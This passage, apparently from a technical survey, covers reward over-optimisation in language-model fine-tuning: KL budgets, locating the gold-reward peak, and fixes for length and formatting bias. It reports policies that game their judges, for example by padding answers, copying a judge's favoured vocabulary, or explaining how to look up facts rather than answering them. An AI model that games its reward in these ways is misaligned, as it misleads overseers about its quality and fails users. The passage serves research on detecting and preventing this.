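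Adding a KL penalty to PPO gave a higher score at each KL but no more gold reward. The penalised runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL but stopped moving along it sooner, so the penalty worked like early stopping. In an online discussion of the paper, Leo Gao said the result had replicated in other environments but was sensitive to training settings. He said the team was less confident in it than in its other results. He guessed that penalised runs need more steps to reach the same KL and that something odd happens in those extra steps.

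The RL formula also predicts the effect of replacing the judge during training, though Gao and colleagues did not test this. They show that if developers train a new judge $k$ times on fresh data, the coefficients stay the same, and distances $d$ add up across rounds, the gain becomes $d(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k)$. The peak then moves to $k$ times the distance, or $k^2$ times the KL, so two rounds would quadruple the useful budget.

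Rafailov and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in gold reward with DPO, but gold reward doesn't always decline over the range in which people train. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps with a small KL penalty, using the average of two larger reward models as gold. In one run, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the score kept rising. Across the four pairings of policy and judge, gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. By the end of training, 41 to 66 percent of the gain in score had no matching gain in gold reward.

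Average gold reward can stay flat while a policy becomes much worse at a particular task. One judge in this experiment favoured displays of diligence, and Llama policies trained against it left 98 percent of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 21 percent before tuning. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The training prompts rarely tested this ability, so average gold reward did not reflect the failure.

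### How the budget grows with preference data

A judge trained on more comparisons should support more optimisation. Aouad and colleagues derive how much more, in a model where gold reward is normally distributed with spread $\sigma$ and a fraction $p$ of all responses are suitable for a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats, they prove that the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

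The part with $K$ is the square-root limit from earlier. The part with $M$ comes from counting the responses that the data cover. Each comparison involves two responses, so the data cover at most $2M$, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. In this model, comparisons give no information about any other response, so the best possible policy picks the best of those $2pM$. The average maximum of $N$ draws from a bell curve is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean, and setting $N = 2pM$ gives the logarithm.

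They also construct a dataset that comes close to the limit. It contains a comparison of every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which is enough to rank them all. The gain approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$, which is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the upper limit for large budgets.

The budget should therefore grow like $\ln M$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while any KL beyond this budget can't be relied on to improve answers. Doubling the number of comparisons adds at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the budget. Since best-of-n uses about $\ln n - 1$ nats, this supports at most about twice as many draws.

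The experiment used 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, sampled from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared by the gold model in 300 pairs per prompt. Ten judges were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, with whole prompts added at a time. Each judge's peak was the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. In fits of $a + b f(M)$ to the ten peaks, $f = \sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation for the smallest judge, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. The pattern held for larger judges, for exponential tilting, and when random labelling errors reversed about a third of the comparisons.

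This is strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, since $\ln M$ without the square root explained 99.0 percent for the same judge and did slightly better with noisy labels. The fits cover only the height of the gold peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so the rule that the budget should grow like $\ln M$ depends on the theory, which gives a limit that levels off rather than falling.

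*Rent-Seeking Language Models* offers some independent support. At best-of-64, the share of the score gain with no matching gain in gold reward was 42 percent when the judges were trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25 percent with 20,000, and 17 percent with 80,000.

### Locating the peak on held-out judgments

None of these formulas gives the coefficients for a new judge, so developers have to measure where the peak is. They need prompts that neither the policy nor the judge was trained on, and judgments from a source that wasn't used to train the judge. People are the obvious choice. A stronger model can replace them, but if it favors long answers as the judge does, the peak will appear too late or not at all.

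For best-of-n, one pool of responses is enough. Draw $N$ responses to each prompt, have the judge score them, and collect a gold judgment for each. If $i$ is a response's rank from the lowest score upwards, it wins a random batch of n when the other $n-1$ responses all rank below it. The chance of that is

$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}.$$

Weighting the gold judgments by $w_i$ and averaging over prompts gives the expected gold reward for every n up to $N$, without drawing new samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* solves for the peak directly. If $g(u)$ is the average gold reward at score rank $u$, differentiating the best-of-n average with respect to n gives the condition

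$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The paper states that gold reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point. That is true if $g$ rises and then falls once, but a $g$ with several peaks can give gold reward several peaks too. Plotting the whole curve is therefore safer than solving for one root. Gold reward may also fall first and then rise, or fall throughout, in which case the best n is 1.

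For a trained policy, we can save checkpoints at roughly equal steps of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, measuring KL per response. At each checkpoint, we sample fresh answers to the same held-out prompts, and raters compare them with the reference policy's answers without knowing which is which. Checkpoints near the peak differ little in quality, so telling them apart takes many prompts. If gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 among answers to the same prompt, distinguishing two checkpoints whose mean gold reward differs by 0.05 takes about 3,200 prompts, with one answer per prompt from each checkpoint. Fitting a curve through all the checkpoints uses the data better than comparing neighbouring ones.

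The fitted peak should be reported with a range for its location, estimated by refitting the curve on many random resamples of the prompts. If that range extends past the largest KL tested, the data are insufficient to locate a peak, and extrapolating the formula doesn't solve this. Otherwise, the earliest checkpoint whose gold reward is statistically indistinguishable from the best is the better choice, because the curve is flat near its peak. Choosing the checkpoint on half the prompts and reporting its quality on the other half prevents noise in the selection from inflating the reported quality.

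The slope formula from Choi and colleagues suggests an earlier warning. At each checkpoint, one can draw several answers per prompt, collect scores and gold judgments, and compute their covariance within prompts. When the covariance approaches zero, further optimisation in the judge's direction will stop improving quality. This is exact only for the tilt, since a training algorithm may also move in other directions.

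*EvalStop* (2026) automatically stops a training job after $k$ consecutive declines in a held-out evaluation and keeps the checkpoint from before the declines began. If quality has levelled off and the errors in each evaluation are independent, any given $k+1$ evaluations show $k$ straight declines by chance with probability $1/(k+1)!$, which is one in six for $k=2$ and one in 24 for $k=3$. A false alarm on a plateau loses no quality, but the rule fails if gold reward falls before it rises.

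### Why a KL limit does not transfer between methods

Gao and colleagues warn against using a best-of-n peak to set the KL budget for RL, because RL needs more KL both to improve answers and to make them worse. If best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, an RL run at 4 nats could still be well short of its peak. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal scores, although RL started with a larger gap between score and gold reward and then reached a higher gold peak.

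Choi and colleagues measured a similar inefficiency in DPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 968 preference pairs and used the ratio of new to old probabilities to reweight 32 fixed answers per prompt. At an average KL of 0.04 nats, DPO gained 0.021 points on a separate reward model, while an exponential tilt of the same answers gained 0.042 at the same KL.

KL also doesn't measure where the judge makes mistakes. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a policy can move far from the reference where the judge is accurate, or exploit one of the judge's mistakes with only a small change. In one case Wahi describes, a revised prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the model's precision at finding defects did not change.

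Training software also reports KL in different ways, which adds to the problem. In the legal experiment of *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL rose from 0.0009 to 0.007. If those values were nats per response, a standard inequality would limit the change in expected accuracy to about 8 percentage points, not 17. Sampling error could explain some of the gap, but the log probably shows KL per token. A team that capped the logged KL at 0.01, thinking it safe, would have allowed the whole decline.

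A KL budget found on one policy may also work for a policy of a different size. When Gao and colleagues optimized 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter policies against the same reward model, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was also nearly the same. If this holds more widely, a developer could find the peak on a small policy and use that KL as the budget for a larger one trained by the same method, but two sizes are limited evidence.

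## Making style dearer without making quality dearer

The KL needed to double the length of a model's answers depends only on the reference policy, so developers can't raise it by changing how they tune the model. They can change how much the reward increases when the answers get longer. A successful fix lowers the reward gained per nat of KL through style without changing the reward gained per nat through quality.

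### Why a stronger KL penalty doesn't do this

A KL penalty subtracts $\beta$ points per nat, whether the nat comes from a change in quality or in style. In the earlier two-feature example with $\sigma_q = 1$ and $b\sigma_s = 0.5$, raising the score by one point takes 0.5 nats through quality and 2 nats through style. At 0.1 points per nat, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.2 points. Doubling the rate raises them to 0.1 and 0.4, so the penalty for style is still four times the penalty for quality. The optimal policy changes both features less, but style still accounts for 20 percent of its KL.

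Training runs show the same tradeoff. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tuned a 7-billion-parameter chat model at several penalty strengths. Heavier penalties limited the growth in length but also lowered the policy's win score against the untuned model. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that a penalty stops a run earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a flawed judge but doesn't repair the judge.

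*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that a KL penalty summed over tokens even favours shortcuts. The paper considers models that earn reward when their final answer matches the most common answer among several attempts. Changing only the final answer adds KL at a few positions, while changing the reasoning adds KL at many. But the total also depends on how much KL each position adds. Suppose half of a model's solutions lead to answer A and half to B, and after a solution that leads to B the model writes A one time in a thousand. Making the model always write A adds about 0.69 nats if it switches to solutions that lead to A, and about 3.5 nats if it keeps the old mix of solutions and changes only the last line. Changing the last line alone never gives a lower exact KL than switching solutions, although training may still find that change first.

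### When a KL penalty costs accuracy

A penalty also preserves whatever mix of good and bad high-scoring answers the reference policy had. *Wrong the Same Way* measured the consequences in a very small transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, that answers 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checker accepts the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem. Before reinforcement learning, the wrong answer had about 13 percent of the probability that the model gave to accepted answers on an average problem.

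When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training without a penalty cut that share to 2.5 percent, and accuracy reached 97.8 percent. With a penalty of 0.3 points per nat, the share did not change, and accuracy reached only 82.1 percent. With the share at its starting level, even a policy that always satisfied the checker would be right only about 87 percent of the time.

The unpenalised run would have removed most of these errors even if each problem had its own copy of the network, because training tends to strengthen whichever accepted answer is already more likely, and that is usually the right one. Sharing weights matters more when the checker accepts the same error on many problems. Training makes an answer more likely on problems where the checker accepts it and less likely where the checker rejects it, and shared weights spread each change to the other problems. Training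 on the other 63 problems therefore makes a wrong answer less likely if it passes on only one problem, but not if it passes on all of them. With shared weights, a wrong answer that passed everywhere ended at 16 percent of the accepted probability on average, with large differences between runs, and at the next larger learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points. With a separate copy of the network for each problem, it fell by 9 points.

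Padding can raise the score on almost any prompt, much like the wrong answer that passes on every prompt, while a correct answer is specific to its question. If the effect also occurs in language models, ordinary training will favour style more than the exponential tilt does. That is a guess, because the experiment used two-digit responses and errors the researchers planted.

The same paper compares two repairs to the checker that remove the same number of errors. Removing the one wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem left accuracy at 98.7 percent, while removing the wrong answers specific to each problem left it at 90.9 percent. At the larger learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. Developers with limited time to fix a judge should probably start with the biases that apply to every prompt.

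### Removing length from the judge

*ODIN* gives the judge two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and trains their sum to predict people's choices. An extra loss term pushes the length output to correlate perfectly with the number of tokens and the quality output not to correlate with it at all. Another term keeps the two outputs' weights orthogonal, so that they depend on different directions in the judge's internal representation. The developers then discard the length output and tune the policy on the quality output.

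After training on 22,065 comparisons, the quality output had a correlation of −0.03 with length. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 69.2 percent, compared with 70.1 for an ordinary judge. But it still favored long answers. It matched people's choices on 82.4 percent of pairs in which they chose the longer answer and on only 45.4 percent of the others. Since people chose the longer answer about 66 percent of the time, the quality output must have favored it about 73 percent of the time, down from 78 for the ordinary judge. One likely reason is that the training loss computes the correlation across a batch of different prompts, where it can be zero even if quality scores and length are positively correlated within prompts.

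Removing all correlation between a judge's scores and length can also remove some of the reward for quality. In the two-feature example with $\sigma_q = 1$ and a correlation of 0.5 between quality and length, the biased judge yields 1.89 points of quality at 2 nats. Removing only the bonus for length would raise that to 2.00. Removing all correlation with length would lower it to 1.73, because the scores would no longer reflect the part of quality that comes with longer answers. When quality varies less, with $\sigma_q = 0.3$, removing all correlation raises the gain from 0.47 to 0.52 points.

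The researchers compared policies at equal length, not at equal KL. Across a large grid of training settings, policies tuned on the quality output got higher GPT-4 scores than the others at the same average length, when that length was 210 tokens or more. Eight students who compared answers from policies of similar length also preferred those from the quality-tuned policies. This is decent evidence that these policies give better answers at a given length, but it doesn't show whether they got more quality from the same KL or just had a higher KL.

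### Putting a length charge in the objective

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract $\alpha$ points per token from the reward that DPO assumes. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta},$$

where $|y|$ is the length in tokens. In the DPO loss, this adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the policy's predicted lead for the preferred answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$. When the preferred answer is longer, its length already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from that pair.

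The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter model, tuned on dialogues and on summaries. In the dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, but ordinary DPO wrote answers about twice as long. With the length penalty added, runs with a weak KL penalty matched the average length of ordinary runs with a strong one. Their win rates were nearly 20 percent higher on dialogue and 15 percent higher on summaries, but their KL was also higher, so the comparison controls for length but not for KL.

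In another, more informative comparison of theirs, the run with the length penalty had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO after two passes through the dialogue data, at less than 40 percent of its KL and with answers almost half as long. The evaluator was GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers, so that bias can't explain the result. But ordinary DPO had peaked within the first tenth of the first pass, and stopping it there would have been a fairer test. The benefit also isn't general, since Rafailov and colleagues later found that a length-corrected DPO did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL.

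### Rescaling the reward

A fixed penalty per token can make brevity the easy way to gain reward. This happens when the penalty is larger than the judge's bonus for length, because shortening answers can take as little KL as lengthening them. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that answers shrank quickly and the task reward fell at every strength of additive penalty tested.

The paper multiplies the reward instead:

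$$\hat r_i = \frac{r_i}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is an answer's length and $\bar\ell$ is the mean length of the answers sampled for the same prompt. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.33$, a reward of 0.9 falls to 0.68 for an answer of average length and to 0.54 for one twice as long. For a poor answer with a reward of 0.2, the same difference in length lowers the reward by only 0.03, so a policy gains little by shortening poor answers. To choose $\alpha$, the researchers looked for the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length still almost always scores above its group's mean.

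For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ordinary GRPO raised the Arena-Hard score from 66.6 to 85.8, while average length grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens. With rescaling, the score was 85.9 at 1,377 tokens. On AlpacaEval, ordinary GRPO lowered the score from 40.1 to 33.9, while rescaling raised it to 44.1. The method also worked on competition maths, where a 7-billion-parameter model reached 60.1 percent with 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1 percent and 11,079 under ordinary GRPO. These comparisons include score and length but not KL.

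### Learning how much of a preference is bias

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, let the data set the size of the correction, for any feature that a script can detect. Their bias-adjusted DPO gives annotator $k$ a number $\theta_k$ for how strongly that annotator favours a declared feature. With $u$ as DPO's usual predicted lead and $\delta$ equal to 1 for an answer that has the feature and 0 otherwise, the probability that the annotator prefers $y_w$ is

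$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(u + \theta_k(\delta_w-\delta_l)\right)}}.$$

Training fits $\theta_k$ and the policy together. A simpler version uses one $\theta$ for everyone. If the favoured feature explains why an answer won, the policy learns less from that comparison.

We can't tell from the votes whether a shared preference is a bias. Adding a constant to the reward for the feature and subtracting it from every $\theta_k$ leaves all predicted votes unchanged, so a feature that improves answers looks the same as one that everyone overrates. In practice, $\theta$ starts at zero and is learned faster than the policy, so it captures the shared preference while the policy keeps using the feature at roughly the reference rate. Declaring a feature therefore means deciding that the preference for it is a bias.

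The researchers tested the method on a known bias by ending each answer with a signature whose first name was woman- or man-coded and black- or white-coded. Sixty simulated annotators voted partly on quality and partly on the name. A 0.5-billion-parameter reference policy gave each group of names about the same probability. The table shows how those probabilities changed. The last column is the KL per token multiplied by the average answer length of 213 tokens.

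| Policy | Woman-coded | Black-coded | Nats per token | Nats per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.038 | 8.1 |
| Bias-adjusted DPO, one $\theta$ per feature | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.026 | 5.5 |
| DPO, then correction of names only | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.022 | 4.7 |

The adjusted method removed 89 percent of DPO's shift on the woman-coded names and 81 percent on the black-coded ones. With the signatures removed, a reward model scored both policies' answers about equally. Results were similar for an 8-billion-parameter model, where the method removed 93 to 95 percent of the shift and KL fell from 0.021 to 0.013 nats per token. The comparisons are not at equal KL, but reaching the same judged quality with about two thirds of the KL is at least as good a result.

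The KL reduction in the small model is about 2.6 nats per response. By the formula for the minimum KL needed to shift a yes-or-no feature, DPO's shift needed at least 0.54 nats for the woman-coded names and 0.61 for the black-coded ones. Only about 84 percent of answers carried a signature, so the combined minimum is close to 1 nat per response. The measured reduction is more than twice that.

Much of the excess probably comes from the choice of individual names. Three names, Latisha, Latonya and Latoya, made up 87 percent of DPO's signatures. If the reference policy had spread its choices evenly over the 18 names in that group, narrowing them to three could add as much as 1.8 nats per signature. Its choices were already uneven, so the true figure is likely lower. The estimate also used answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with unlikely tokens removed, which can distort the measured KL.

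The last row of the table supports the view that the nats came from the signatures. The researchers trained the finished DPO policy further on pairs of its own answers that differed only in the signed name, without using annotators. KL fell by about 3.4 nats per response, while length and judged quality stayed about the same. So roughly 40 percent of the DPO policy's KL had come from the choice of which name to sign.

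### Equal preferences, unequal effects

Ferrara and colleagues also used 30,847 real votes from 227 annotators. An answer counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer, and as formatted if it contained Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. The annotators favoured both features by about 2.7 to 1. DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens but raised the Markdown rate only from 58 to 62 percent, a change smaller than its margin of error. The 8-billion-parameter model's answers grew by 68 tokens, and their Markdown rate barely rose.

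A difference between the KL needed for style and for quality is one possible explanation, but the averages seem to differ in the wrong direction. Lengthening answers by a third takes about 0.26 nats if lengths are log-normal with a log-spread of 0.4. Raising Markdown from 58 to 80 percent would take 0.11 nats at the pooled rates. The run used about 12.7 nats per response.

Pooled rates can badly understate the KL needed to raise the rate of a style feature, though. If the reference policy always uses Markdown on 58 percent of prompts and almost never on the rest, a moderate increase in the log-odds of Markdown changes the answers to few prompts. In the signature experiment, DPO raised the log-odds of a woman-coded name by 3.3. The same increase would take Markdown from 58 to 97 percent if every prompt started at 58 percent. If 58 percent of prompts always got Markdown and the rest started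 at one answer in a thousand, the overall rate would rise only to 59 percent.

DPO also had more than twice as many votes to learn from about length as about Markdown. One answer was much longer than the other in 58.7 percent of the votes, but only 26.4 percent compared an answer with Markdown to one without. DPO did learn something about Markdown, since its implicit reward predicted held-out votes 6.6 percentage points better when the answers differed in Markdown than when they didn't. For length, the difference was 12.6 points.

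The measurements may also have missed some of the formatting. The researchers adjusted the Markdown rate to the reference policy's mix of lengths, which removes any formatting that came with longer answers. A yes-or-no rate also misses extra headings in an answer that already had one. Separating these explanations would require several reference answers to each prompt, to measure how much KL divergence it takes to raise each feature, and a training set with equally many votes on both features.

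The bias-adjusted version removed 45 percent of the small model's added length without changing the KL per token (0.033 nats) or the judge score. For the larger model, the KL per token was also unchanged, but the judge score fell from 6.5 to 6.1. That judge ranked all the methods in order of answer length, so the score may have fallen only because the answers were shorter.

### Pressure that moves to another feature

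A fix for one feature can increase another. Suppose length, formatting and quality are independent and contribute spreads of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 points to the score. At 2 nats, formatting and quality each add 0.41 points. If the judge stops rewarding length and the policy still uses 2 nats, they each add 0.71. The policy gets better, but also more heavily formatted. If $\beta$ is fixed instead, the KL falls and neither contribution changes, so any increase in formatting must have another cause, such as a correlation between features.

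In a single run, Ferrara and colleagues found that Park's length penalty did harm at its published strength of 0.02. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, the judge scored them below the untuned model's, and the Markdown rate rose to 70 percent, compared with 62 percent under ordinary DPO. The Markdown rate is adjusted to the reference policy's lengths, so it depends heavily on the few answers that stayed long. A weaker penalty of 0.005 did not produce the rise.

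In the signature experiment, when the researchers declared only woman-coded names as a bias, black-coded names stayed at 0.99 and the method removed only 28 percent of the shift it was meant to correct. DPO was concentrating on names that were both black- and woman-coded, so the undeclared shift toward black-coded names also made woman-coded names more frequent.

*Reward Bias Substitution* reports the problem in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each setting. The penalty shortened answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.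 Plausibly, it discouraged caveats because they make answers longer. At 4 points per 100 tokens, a 15-token caveat lowers the reward by 0.6 points.

The paper also proves that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful fix from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if every answer's true quality is known. Scores on the tuned policy's own answers can distinguish the two. Park and colleagues found a simple example with DPO. Its implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the preference data, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variation in that reward on the policy's own answers.

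### Testing a fix

None of the 30 published methods surveyed in *Reward Bias Substitution* came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it or overcorrecting. A convincing test needs at least the following.

- **Equal KL per response.** Train with and without the fix at several penalty strengths, plot quality against KL, and compare the curves at the same KL. Nats per token can reverse the order when lengths differ. In the experiment with real votes, the weaker length charge used 0.035 nats per token and ordinary DPO 0.033, but per response the figures were 10.9 and 12.7.
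- **Features that the fix doesn't mention.** Measure formatting, expressed confidence, flattery and factual accuracy on the tuned policy's own answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends repeating this with at least two reference policies.
- **A judge that doesn't reward length.** Stripping the markup from every answer before scoring removes the effect of formatting, but no similar edit removes length. Raters can compare answers of similar length instead, and padding a sample of answers with empty sentences will reveal whether an automatic judge gives points for them.
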